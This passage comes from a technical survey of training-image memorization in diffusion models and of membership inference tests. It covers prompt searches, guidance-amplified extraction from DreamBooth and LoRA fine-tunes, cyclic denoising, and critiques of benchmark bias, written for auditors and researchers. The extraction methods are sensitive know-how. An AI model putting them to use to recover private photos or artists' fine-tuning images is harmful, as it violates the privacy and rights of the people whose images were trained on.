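Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only with captions that had scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1, entering about 100 of them into Midjourney by hand. The counts for these two models therefore show that some copies carry over to other models, but not how many images each model has memorized. OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1, kept most of the copying, so people who build on a model that copies its training images inherit the problem.

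Webster's method still needs captions from the training data. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), in *MemBench*, search for the prompts themselves. Their score is the size of the difference between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions at the first step, which is large for prompts that trigger copies. The search starts from a sentence of blanks and repeats three moves:

1. Pick a random position in the sentence.
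2. Ask BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, for likely words in that position, and score the sentence with each one.
3. Choose one of these words at random, strongly favouring those with high scores.

They then generated 100 pictures from each promising prompt and looked for a group of at least 20 similar ones, using SSCD to measure similarity. A reverse image search found matching pictures on the web, and a person confirmed each match.

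This search took about two hours on one A100 GPU per memorized image. Scoring 13 million prompts from real users and testing the best 200 took 5.7 hours per image. PEZ, adapted to the same score, found nothing, although readable triggers clearly exist.

Hong and colleagues found 151 memorized images for Stable Diffusion 1 and 55 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 111 and 25 in Webster's data by their count. They began some searches from Webster's prompts, so not all of these are new. Many of the images were photographs of products still on sale.

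Because this method searches the web instead of the training set, it can be used on models whose developers keep their data secret. But it can confirm only copies of pictures that a search engine has indexed. If a model reproduced a private medical scan, the search would find no match, and the auditor might dismiss the scan as an ordinary output.

### Models personalized on a few pictures

Many people fine-tune a public model on a handful of pictures of one object, person or art style, then post the result on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. DreamBooth, a common method, retrains most of the weights, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra layers. The original model is usually public too, so anyone trying to extract the pictures can compare the two models to see what fine-tuning changed.

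Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from the original distribution of pictures, p_base, to the distribution of the new training pictures, q:

p_fine(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with more training. A network's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, so this assumption gives an estimate of what a network fully trained on the new pictures would predict:

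f_q = f_fine + (w − 1) · (f_fine − f_base), with w = 1/λ

If the original model predicts 0.5 for one pixel's noise, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.6 and w is 3, the attack uses 0.5 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.8. This works like classifier-free guidance, but it amplifies the effect of fine-tuning instead of the effect of the prompt. When the training caption is available, Wu and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model's prediction with the caption to the original model's prediction without a prompt, which amplifies both effects.

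The attack generates 50 times as many images as the training set contains and groups them by SSCD similarity. It raises the similarity required within a group until the number of groups equals the number of training images, then takes the most central image from each group. For a model fine-tuned on five images, generation takes about 14 minutes on one A100.

The table gives the share of training images that the attack recovered, first at a similarity above 0.7 and then above 0.6. People had posted the ten public models on Hugging Face along with their training sets.

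| Fine-tuned on | Method | Ordinary guidance | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 objects, 4–6 photos each | DreamBooth | 15% / 36% | 25% / 45% |
| 20 artists, 10 works each | DreamBooth | 3% / 11% | 6% / 22% |
| Public models | DreamBooth | 4% / 20% | 13% / 38% |
| 30 objects, 4–6 photos each | LoRA | 1% / 5% | 4% / 18% |
| 20 artists, 10 works each | LoRA | 0% / 1% | 1% / 5% |
| Public models | LoRA | 0% / 4% | 2% / 11% |

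Wu and colleagues say they extracted about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases. That figure fits the looser threshold better than the usual 0.7, at which only the DreamBooth models of objects pass 20%. Still, the attack reached 13% on DreamBooth models that other people had made for their own purposes, while Nasr and colleagues got copies from only 0.03% of the captions they tried on Stable Diffusion itself.

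An artist who suspects that someone fine-tuned a model on their drawings could use the extracted pictures as evidence. The attack always returns as many pictures as there are expected training images, and most are not copies at a similarity threshold of 0.7, so the artist has to compare them with the original drawings. Photographs of the same object can also look alike without copying, so the auditor should measure how similar the outputs are to photographs of that object that the model did not train on, especially before relying on a score near 0.6.

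The attack assumes that the auditor knows the caption and the number of training images. Wu and colleagues recovered part of the caption by examining how fine-tuning had changed the first layer that processes the text. Extraction also gets harder as the training set grows. In one test, randomly distorting the training images lowered the share recovered at the 0.6 threshold from 35% to 3%, but it also made the model's generated images largely unusable.

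### Repeatedly adding and removing noise

Generating pictures independently can miss a memorized image that the model rarely produces. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) instead use each output as the next starting point. Beginning with any picture, including pure noise, they add noise up to an intermediate level, remove it all, and repeat this for 10,000 cycles without a prompt.

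The method measures how similar each cycle's result is to the previous one. If the image hardly changes for hundreds of cycles, it may be memorized, and a reverse image search can look for the original. López Amado and colleagues' test also feeds the output back into the network, but it adds no noise and needs the candidate image at the start.

Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove why an ideal network would get stuck on a training image. Starting from training image x_i, one cycle returns exactly to it with a probability of at least

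1 − ½ · Σ_j exp(−d_ij² / (8q))

where d_ij is its distance to each other training image and q is the variance of the added noise. Take the earlier toy training set of 0 and 10. With noise of standard deviation 1, a cycle that starts at 0 returns there with a probability of at least 0.999998, so the chance of staying for all 10,000 cycles is at least 98%. With noise of standard deviation 10, the guaranteed minimum falls to 56% per cycle, or 0.3% for ten cycles in a row. Images far from all others are therefore the hardest to dislodge.

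Sharma and Martiniani found that the amount of noise determined what came out of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They describe it by γ, the share of the 50 sampling steps in each cycle:

- Up to about 0.4, the pictures settled into flat colours, stripes or simple shapes.
- At moderate values, they settled into logos and placeholder images from shopping sites.
- At higher values, they settled into product photographs and furnished rooms.
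- Close to 1, each cycle erased nearly everything from the last, so the pictures kept changing.

At a γ of 0.86, one run stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles, then moved to a room with a white sofa. Sellers of wall art on many websites had pasted different pictures into images of these rooms. Somepalli's team had already found both rooms among the images that Stable Diffusion copies most, and had traced them to duplicates in LAION. This confirms that the method can find training data without being given it.

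Finding each image takes a lot of computation. A cycle at 0.86 takes 43 passes, so 10,000 cycles take 430,000 passes, enough to generate 8,600 ordinary pictures. Sharma and Martiniani do not know what share of the memorized images one set of runs recovers. They list web matches for eleven attractors, nearly all of them logos, products and shop templates, so we can infer little from their results about how well the method would find a private photograph that appeared once.

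They also tested whether pictures generated from prompts persisted after the prompt was removed. For "Ann Graham Lotz", a caption that triggers a known copy, four of five runs kept the picture for 1,000 further cycles. The prompt "Abbey Road album cover" produced a picture that resembled the cover but changed slightly in every cycle, and it disappeared within a few cycles without the prompt. Two known copies, of the footballer Freddy Adu and of a picture for a Netflix headline, did not survive in any of five runs. Persistence without the prompt is therefore good evidence of memorization, but the test misses some copies.

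The auditor must control the sampler to run this test, so it does not work on a service that returns only finished images. SIDE, another method for models without prompts, is more complex. According to Sharma and Martiniani, it groups the model's own outputs, trains an extra network or layers on these groups, and uses the groups in place of captions to steer generation.

### What memorized images have in common

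Duplication is the clearest common factor among the extracted images. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. Their search started from duplicated images, which exaggerates the pattern, but controlled experiments support the link. In Ma and colleagues' face models, copying rose with the number of duplicates. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986.

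That 23% drop is modest, and duplication alone is not enough to cause copying, since most of the 350,000 most duplicated captions produced no copies. Webster found that the images Stable Diffusion copies exactly tend to have the same caption on many of their duplicates, while other highly duplicated images more often appear with varying captions. This makes sense if the model learns to connect a particular text with a particular picture.

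Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, found that text affects copying about as much as duplication does. Copying was common in their models trained with captions but often absent in those trained without them. They proposed randomizing and varying the captions during training to reduce it. The experiments on CIFAR-10 show that models without captions can still copy, but those models were small and made thousands of passes over their data.

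Templates survive deduplication because their versions differ. Hong and colleagues looked up the images that Stable Diffusion 2 reproduces and often found more than 100 pictures on the web with the same layout in different colours. A model that sees one layout that many times can memorize it even though no complete picture appears often. Webster suggests a looser filter that also removes images with similar content.

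Unusual images are also at risk, even without duplicates. Nasr and colleagues ranked training images by their average distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's vector space and tried to extract the most isolated ones. They extracted 3 of the top 500 from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data, but none of the top 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. So a person's photograph that appears only once on the web may still be extractable, depending on the model.

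Nasr and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to Imagen's larger size, which gives it more capacity to store individual images. But Imagen also trained for more steps on a smaller dataset, and any of these could explain the result. Their CIFAR-10 comparison is better controlled because all the models trained on the same data. They found that models that generated better images copied more of their training data, and that diffusion models copied more than GANs (an older kind of image generator) of equal quality. The best GAN copied 150 images, while a diffusion model with the same quality score copied 301.

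Some images also seem easier to memorize than others, whatever the model. In a separate comparison, Nasr and colleagues extracted 361 images from a GAN, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 from the diffusion models. If each model had memorized images at random, about ten would be expected to overlap. Nasr and colleagues do not know what makes these images special, but a developer could remove the images extracted from one model before training the next.

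### How a copy forms during generation

Kim and colleagues trace how the prediction for a memorized caption turns into a finished copy. At any timestep, the error in the noise prediction and the error in the clean prediction are linked:

squared denoising error = a_t / (1 − a_t) · squared error of the clean prediction

At Stable Diffusion's last timestep, the squared denoising error is 0.00468 times the squared error in the predicted clean image, or more than 200 times smaller. A prediction can therefore be far from the training image even when its denoising error is small, and a seemingly negligible reduction in that error can turn a blurry first prediction into a recognizable copy.

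The rest of the process spreads the caption's effect. After the first step, the guided latent already leans towards the training image, and the sampler gives it to the network for both the prompted and the unprompted predictions. The unprompted prediction therefore starts to lean the same way, although it never receives the caption. At the last step, the remaining error is

final error = error of the prompted prediction + (g − 1) · (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

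At a guidance scale of 7.5, a difference of 0.01 between the two predictions adds 0.065 to the final picture. A near-exact copy usually requires both predictions to end up close to the training image.

Some detectors look for this agreement between the two predictions, but Kim and colleagues show that agreement alone does not prove copying, because both predictions could agree on a different picture. Their proofs, which assume ideal predictions, explain how copying can happen but cannot be used to predict which captions will trigger it in a real network.

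### Signs of memorization before copies appear

Diffusion models usually learn to make good new pictures well before they start copying their training images. Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that the training time needed to produce good pictures barely depends on the size of the training set, while the time until copying starts grows in proportion to it. A developer can therefore stop training after the pictures become good but before copying starts, and larger datasets leave more time to do so.

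Verma and colleagues looked for early signs of memorization inside that gap. They measured how strongly the network's predictions pull nearby points toward an image. When a network begins to memorize an image, the pull points inward from all sides and forms a basin around it, like the hollow that a marble rolls into. They trained a model on 1,024 small grey portraits and compared the pull around training images with the pull around portraits that they had held back:

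| Training step | What changed |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | The denoising error on held-back portraits reached its lowest point |
| 65,000 | The pull around training images became visibly stronger than around held-back ones |
| 90,000 | The first copy appeared among generated pictures |
| 155,000 | More than 1% of generated pictures were copies |

The basins therefore formed 25,000 steps before the first copy. An auditor without the training set can run a similar comparison between the model's own outputs and held-out images of the same kind, because the pull around the outputs was almost the same as around the training images. Such held-out images could be hard to find for a model trained on an unknown mixture of web images.

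Cycling can get copies out of a model at this stage. In one model trained on 4,096 portraits, 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies, but after 500 cycles at a γ of 0.10, the share passed 30%. Some earlier versions of the models produced copies only after cycling. Counting copies among ordinary outputs therefore measures what typical users will see, but may greatly understate what someone can extract on purpose.

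These experiments also weaken the main signal that Sharma and Martiniani use. Verma and colleagues found that a picture can stay stable through hundreds of cycles without matching any training image. In an early CIFAR-10 model, 50.9% of runs at a γ of 0.05 settled on such pictures, including stripes and nearly plain colours. The share fell to 16.0% later in training and to 0.98% by the end. Some of these pictures contained recognizable objects, so the auditor can't dismiss false alarms by eye and still needs a match with a real image.

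On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the extra computation brought less benefit. Verma and colleagues compared the pull with and without the prompt for 500 captions that trigger copies and 2,000 that don't. After 60 cycles, this identified 86.6% of the triggering captions at a false positive rate of 1%, up from 52.6% before cycling. Comparing the two noise predictions once, without cycling, takes much less computation and found 83.8%, with a higher AUC (0.990 against 0.944). Cycling did better when the captions that don't trigger copies came from LAION, finding 82% against 74%. The single comparison is still the sensible place to start when screening a long list of captions.

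### Why so much evidence comes from one old model

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, remains the standard test case. Both cyclic denoising teams used it in 2026 for their only experiments on a large text-to-image model, and Wu and colleagues used it as their default. It is convenient because its weights and training data are public and researchers know hundreds of captions that make it reproduce training images. They can therefore test a new method on known copies before applying it to a model whose copies are unknown.

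Stable Diffusion 1 is also an unusually easy target because its developers did not remove near-duplicates from the training data. Webster found 71 exact copies in Stable Diffusion 1 and 4 in Stable Diffusion 2, while the number of templates fell only from 45 to 21. Deduplication therefore probably makes whole copies much rarer in later models but leaves shared layouts as the main problem. It does not protect people whose pictures someone uses for fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, a newer and larger model, on the works of four artists, they recovered 25% of the images at a similarity of 0.6, compared with 35% from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

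An auditor of a newer open model should search that model directly instead of reusing captions that worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Hong and colleagues have run their prompt search on Stable Diffusion 3, and cyclic denoising needs neither captions nor training data. If a search finds nothing, the auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few known pictures until it reproduces them, then check whether the same search finds them. Without this check, the search may have found nothing only because the method does not work on that model.

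## Checking the accuracy claimed for a membership test

The published accuracy of a membership test depends heavily on the model and images used to measure it. SecMI, the test based on a DDIM round trip, worked well on a small CIFAR-10 model but did little better than guessing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when members and non-members had matching distributions.

Before relying on a reported score, an auditor can ask how many times the model trained on each member and whether the members and non-members came from the same source. The auditor can also ask whether a classifier that never sees the model does just as well, and whether the threshold works on images that weren't used to set it.

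In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) ran existing tests under five conditions that differ on these points, a benchmark they call CopyMark. The table gives the AUC for SecMI and PIA, then the TPR and FPR on fresh images for two classifiers, the gradient test by Pang and colleagues and one that uses only the images.

| Model | Members / non-members | Passes | SecMI | PIA | Gradient test | Images only |
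|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | CelebA / FFHQ | 500 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 95% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / COCO | 1 | 0.699 | 0.762 | 86% / 10% | 90% / 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION / LAION | 1 | 0.523 | 0.535 | 70% / 27% | 46% / 39% |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / COCO | 1 | 0.500 | 0.518 | 89% / 31% | 88% / 16% |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru / HakuBooru | 1 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 57% / 42% | 42% / 31% |

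CommonCanvas-XL has the same architecture as SDXL but was trained on Creative Commons pictures. Kohaku-XL is SDXL fine-tuned on 5.2 million comic images.

### Passes over the training data

Liang and You list 300 to 500 passes over the training data for the ImageNet models in earlier papers, and 400 or 4,096 for the CIFAR-10 models. Developers train small models this long to improve the generated images, but the long training also lowers the denoising error on the training images. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), an early study on faces and medical images, identified 100% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Its attacks got weaker as the training set grew.

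Large models train on most of their images about once. Liang and You suggest that training on an image once may lower its error by less than the error varies between noise draws. Duplicated images are an exception, because the model trains on every copy.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, compared membership tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 633 Pokémon drawings and used the other 200 as non-members. At a false positive rate of 1%, the loss threshold found 80.9% of members and their best test found 99.5%. On the original model, with images from its own training data, the loss threshold found 1.9% and the best of their tests found 2.5% at the same false positive rate, compared with 1% for random guessing.

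### The source of the non-members

Stable Diffusion's developers did not set aside part of LAION for testing, so researchers had to find non-members elsewhere. Several chose COCO, which consists of everyday photographs, while LAION also has many product shots, posters and logos.

Without using a diffusion model, Liang and You measured how different the LAION and COCO images look. They turned each image into a CLIP vector, compressed the vectors to three numbers and found the plane that best separated the two sets. It put 88% of the LAION images and 82% of the COCO photographs on the correct side. When both sets came from LAION, a plane found the same way did little better than chance on new images.

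For that second comparison they followed Dubiński and colleagues, who had built a benchmark called LAION-mi in three steps:

1. They took candidate non-members from the part of LAION with captions in other languages, which Stable Diffusion did not train on. LAION's creators had translated these captions into English by machine.
2. They compared each candidate with up to 40 of its closest matches in the English part and discarded it if any was too similar. This removed about 75% of the candidates. They then checked 300 of the rest by eye and found no duplicates.
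3. They trained a classifier to tell members' captions from non-members' captions and kept only members that it mistook for non-members. They did this three times, adding a new classifier each time.

Before the third step, a simple classifier could separate the captions with 90% accuracy. Afterwards its accuracy was close to chance.

On the LAION images, SecMI's AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.523 and PIA's from 0.762 to 0.535. The AUC of PFAMI, which compares an image's error with the errors of crops from it, fell from 0.587 to 0.510. At an FPR of 1%, the three tests found between 1.3% and 1.6% of members. SecMI flagged 32 of the 2,500 members (1.28%) and about 25 of the 2,500 non-members, a difference that chance could easily produce.

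LAION-mi should even favour the tests slightly, because Dubiński and colleagues removed near-duplicates only from the non-members. The members can still include heavily duplicated images, which are the easiest to detect. But about 10% of LAION's links are dead, so some supposed members may never have been in the training data, which would lower the tests' measured accuracy.

### A classifier that never sees the model

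If a classifier can separate members from non-members without access to the diffusion model, a membership test may be relying on the same difference between the two sets. Liang and You trained ConvNeXt, an ordinary image classifier, on 2,500 members and 2,500 non-members. On new images from LAION and COCO, it classified 90% of members and 12% of non-members as members.

The AUC of a yes-or-no verdict is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, which is 0.89 for the classifier. SecMI and PIA, which had access to Stable Diffusion, got only 0.70 and 0.76, so their scores are weak evidence of membership. They might still do better than the classifier at a very low FPR, but Liang and You do not give a usable figure for the classifier there.

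Matching two collections on average doesn't fully solve the problem. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found traces of the machine translation in LAION-mi's captions. For example, 0.3% of members' captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation program cannot output, and none of the non-members' captions did. A few members' captions also contained Cyrillic letters.

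They then searched 80% of the captions for strings of up to five characters that were much more common among members. In the remaining 20%, they flagged every caption that contained one of these strings, which identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The best test that Dubiński and colleagues ran with full access to the model found 2.5%.

A membership test can identify a few members reliably even when its average accuracy is low. A rule that finds 8.9% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members is right 54% of the time on an equal mix of the two, barely better than guessing. But it is more useful than most of the membership tests on this benchmark, because about 90% of the images it flags in that mix are members.

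Captions matter most for tests that use them, but images can have similar traces. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that features of the samples alone beat the best known attacks on most benchmarks that combine data types such as images and text. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger pool, so that the rest of the pool can supply non-members.

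Do and Alabi reported in August 2026 that DIME found 15% of members at a false positive rate of 1% on a large ImageNet model. They took the non-members from the later ImageNetV2 collection and compared DIME only with other membership tests. Some of the 15% could therefore come from differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

### Testing the threshold on fresh images

The gradient test shows why the threshold needs a separate check. Its classifier perfectly separated members from non-members among the 5,000 images it was trained on, with an AUC of 1.000. When Liang and You ran it on 5,000 new images from LAION, it found 70% of the members but also flagged 27% of the non-members. An auditor who trusted the first result would have wrongly accused developers of training on those non-members.

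SecMI and PIA each have only one threshold to fit, and their false positive rate stayed just under 1% on the new LAION images, so their results, though poor, are reliable.

The gradient test may still detect some real evidence of membership. On the new LAION images, its verdicts have an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for the classifier given only the images. But the gradients also depend on the captions, so the gradient classifier could have learned the translation traces. Researchers could check this by training the same classifier on gradients from a model trained on neither set. On Kohaku-XL, whose members and non-members come from one collection, the gradient test's verdicts had an AUC of only 0.57.

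Results can also depend on which images researchers pick. Dubiński and colleagues found that some random splits of the same images gave results almost ten times better than others, so they tested every method on 100 random subsets and reported the mean and standard deviation. Their best test on LAION-mi had a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

DIME's best result on CIFAR-10 passes this check, because Do and Alabi chose the settings on one set of images and measured the final score on another, but it fails the first check because the model was heavily over-trained.

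### From error rates to odds

A flag multiplies the odds that an image is a member by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR / FPR

Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that an image was in the training set. On the LAION images, SecMI has a TPR of 1.28% at an FPR of 1%, so a flag raises the odds to 1.28 to 1, or a probability of 56%. A flag from the gradient test, which has a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 27%, raises the probability to 72%. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the likelihood ratio attack found 71% of members at an FPR of 1% on small CIFAR-10 models, so a flag from it would raise the probability to 98.6%.

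The share of members among the screened images matters just as much. If only one in 1,000 is a member, an image flagged by the strong CIFAR-10 test has about a 7% chance of being a member, and one flagged by SecMI has a 0.13% chance. To raise that chance to 95%, a test that finds 71% of members would need an FPR of about 0.004%. At that rate, an auditor would have to test roughly 27,000 non-members to expect one false alarm.

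A negative result also multiplies the odds of membership by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). From even odds, the strong test would lower the probability of membership to 23%. SecMI would lower it only to 49.9%, so a developer cannot use a negative result from SecMI to show that a picture was not in the training data.

All these figures assume that the measured FPR holds for the candidate image. If researchers measured it on COCO photographs and the candidate is a product shot, the true FPR for product shots could be much higher. When a commercial model's training data is secret, it is hard to know which non-members are comparable to the candidate.

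### SD-MIA: testing pre-training data from finished images

Qi and colleagues accept that older tests fail on pre-training data, the large collection on which developers first train a model. Their own test, SD-MIA, changes the caption instead of the image. They expect a model to link a training image not only to its exact caption but also to similar captions, so rewording the caption should change the output less for members. The test needs only finished pictures:

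1. GPT-5 rewrites the caption in three ways, by changing only the wording, by changing the artistic style and by changing the subject.
2. The image model generates ten pictures from each rewritten caption.
3. An image-captioning model describes the candidate and each generated picture. CLIP then turns the pictures and descriptions into vectors, which give a similarity score.
4. The test averages the highest scores and subtracts the same score for pictures generated from the original caption.

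If the original caption is unknown, a captioning model writes one, which makes the results slightly worse.

The table gives the results for pre-trained models, along with those of the loss threshold.

| Model | SD-MIA, AUC | SD-MIA, TPR at 5% FPR | Loss threshold, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.2 | 0.663 | 16.7% | 0.516 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.662 | 15.8% | 0.529 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.659 | 13.7% | 0.538 |
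| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.669 | 18.3% | 0.421 |

SD-MIA also beat a rival test on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Even if these scores come entirely from membership, a flag is weak evidence that a particular image was in the training data. For the three older models, the true positive rate is about three times the false positive rate, so a flag raises a 50% chance of membership to between 73% and 77%.

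SD-MIA does well on two of the checks. Qi and colleagues used pre-trained models, so over-training is not a concern, and the test doesn't need a trained classifier that could overfit. Its comparison of members with non-members is less convincing.

For the older models, the SD-MIA paper used LAION-mi. It checked for bias by training a classifier on CLIP vectors, which was right 53.3% of the time, and took this as evidence that the benchmark is effectively unbiased. But the caption rule that Das and colleagues found is right about 54% of the time and still identifies 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%. Flagging 4% of the remaining images at random would raise the FPR to 5% and the TPR to 12.6%. SD-MIA's TPR of 13.7% to 16.7% is only slightly better, even though the caption rule never uses the model.

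SD-MIA could also pick up translation traces, because it depends on captions. A clumsily machine-translated caption might produce pictures that look less like the original, and GPT-5 might remove the clumsiness when it rewrites the caption. The score would then differ between the two groups for reasons unrelated to training.

The benchmark for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the commercial models has bigger problems. Qi and colleagues took members from LAION, assuming that these models had trained on it, and non-members from photographs posted on Flickr since January 2025, so the two sets differ in source and date. They filtered the images so that the two sets had similar CLIP vectors, and a classifier using these vectors identified an image's set correctly only 51.8% of the time. Even so, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, SecMI had an AUC of 0.347 and the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.421. Scores so far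 below 0.5 suggest the sets differ in ways the CLIP check missed.

Qi and colleagues also combined the scores of 30 images to test whether a model had been trained on a whole collection, and the AUC rose above 0.95. Combining scores makes any consistent difference between training and non-training images easier to detect, including a difference in source or captions, so this result needs the same checks.

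### An independent retest

Cha, Murata and colleagues reran SD-MIA on LAION-mi in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (November 2026). They used 6,400 members and 6,400 non-members, and matched the two groups on how well each image fits its caption. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SD-MIA's AUC was 0.571, down from the 0.659 that Qi and colleagues reported, and its TPR was 11.2% at an FPR of 5%.

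The extra matching may have removed part of the difference that SD-MIA had picked up, though differences in how the two teams ran the test could also explain the drop. Cha and colleagues also ran SD-MIA on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 they had fine-tuned on Flickr30k, COCO and Pokémon pictures, with members and non-members drawn from the same dataset. Its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52. If SD-MIA detects memorized links between captions and pictures, it should work better on fine-tuned models, which memorize more. The low AUC therefore suggests that much of its success on LAION-mi came from the benchmark.

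Cha and colleagues also propose a test of their own, LoFIT, which needs access to the network's noise predictions. It adds noise to the image, then compares the prediction for the original caption with predictions for other captions:

score = average of (r · δ) / ‖δ‖

Here r is the error of the prediction with the original caption, and δ is the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it. Suppose the true noise at one pixel is 0.5 and the network predicts 0.7 with the original caption, so r is 0.2. If another caption gives 0.6, the error falls and the score is −0.2. If it gives 0.9, the score is 0.2. Replacing the original caption should reduce the error less for a training image, so a high score suggests membership.

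The table compares the AUC of four tests on pre-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two models fine-tuned on Flickr30k. CLiD is the test that compares errors with and without the true caption.

| Test | Pre-trained SD 1.5 | Fine-tuned SD 1.4 | Fine-tuned SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.527 | 0.524 | 0.514 |
| SD-MIA | 0.571 | 0.519 | – |
| CLiD | 0.557 | 0.718 | 0.866 |
| LoFIT | 0.602 | 0.935 | 0.978 |

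On the fine-tuned SDXL, LoFIT found 71.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, so if half the images tested were members, a flagged image would have a 98.6% chance of being one. On the pre-trained model it found 10.1% at an FPR of 5%, which lowers that chance to 67%. The 10.1% is also below the 12.6% that an auditor could get from the caption rule, although the two figures come from different samples of LAION-mi. Including the rewritten captions made the test worse on LAION-mi, and Cha and colleagues left them out there, so even the 0.602 may be slightly too high.

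### Why fine-tuned models remain exposed

Fine-tuning usually makes many passes over a small collection, so each picture has much more influence on the weights. Dubiński and colleagues saved their Pokémon model every 5,000 steps, and the loss threshold found more members at the later checkpoints. An auditor can often also run the public base model and use its errors to correct for each picture's difficulty, as Joseph and Hoshen did.

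A membership test can work with only a model's finished images. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, Pang and Wang (2025) generate several images from the candidate's caption and measure how similar they are to the candidate. A classifier trained on shadow models then decides whether the candidate is a member. On versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they fine-tuned on three datasets, the AUC was 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93.

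Pang and Wang targeted fine-tuning data because more and more people adapt downloaded models, and because experiments on pre-training data would cost far more. Qi and colleagues later ran the test on pre-training data and got AUCs of 0.60 to 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 1.2 to 1.5. Some of Pang and Wang's scenarios also give the attacker a large advantage, since half of the attacker's own pictures come from the target model's training set.

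The case study of seven models from Civitai, each imitating an artist or style, is weaker evidence. The generated pictures had an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.92 to works by the imitated artist, while pictures generated for unrelated images had a similarity of 0.40 to 0.49 to their originals. But a picture in the style of van Gogh would resemble his paintings even if the model had not trained on the paintings being compared. A fairer test would compare paintings in the training set with others by the same artist that the developer left out.

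The number of passes over the training data matters more than whether a model is fine-tuned. Kohaku-XL is fine-tuned, but it was trained with only one pass over 5.2 million pictures, and SecMI and PIA could not distinguish members from non-members.

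## Proving that a model was trained on particular images

An image owner who gets a low denoising error still has to convince someone else, such as a judge, who cannot see the training set. Researchers often present membership inference as the way to do this. In August 2026, Do and Alabi wrote that a successful test would let an artist "establish" whether a developer had used a specific image. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no membership test can prove that a large commercial model was trained on a specific image, however much the tests improve.

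### The missing comparison

Their argument has four steps:

1. A test result is convincing only if it would be unlikely had the developer not used the image. The owner therefore has to show that the test has a low false positive rate.
2. For a given image, that rate depends on how models behave when they train without it. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected the image and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false positive rate is the chance that a model trained after the deletion would still trigger the test.
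3. An outsider cannot train such models. The rest of the training data and the training recipe are secret, and even one run is expensive. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, put the cost for Stable Diffusion at about $600,000.
4. The outsider therefore cannot bound the false positive rate, so the test result is not proof.

Researchers usually publish the share of non-member images that a test flags on a single model. Zhang and colleagues show that this rate can be very different from the probability that the test wrongly flags a particular image. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain photograph have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every other non-member image always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag this photograph for half of those models, but its false positive rate on the other non-members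 would be zero.

That example is artificial, but plain pictures cause the same problem because almost any model denoises them well. A threshold that flags only 1% of a varied set of non-members may flag nearly all plain pictures that the model wasn't trained on.

*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can test whether a suspect model was copied from its own. The company keeps a subset of its training images secret (5,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment) and checks whether the suspect model denoises them better than public models that never trained on them. The public models serve as a baseline for models that weren't copied. An artist can't make this comparison as easily, because the public models may have trained on the artist's pictures too.

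Joseph and Hoshen got their best results by comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base model. But fine-tuning on an artist's other paintings would probably also lower the error on the disputed painting, even if that painting was not in the training data. A fairer comparison would be with a copy of the base model that the owner fine-tunes on those other paintings. This takes little enough compute to be practical, but the owner would have to guess what else the developer used.

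### Other images as a substitute

Researchers who cannot train models without a disputed image usually compare it with other images. This comparison is sound only if any of the others could just as easily have been the disputed one.

Pictures taken after the model's training cut-off are the most common choice, since the model cannot have trained on them. But they differ from older pictures in subject, camera and style, and the model may respond to those differences.

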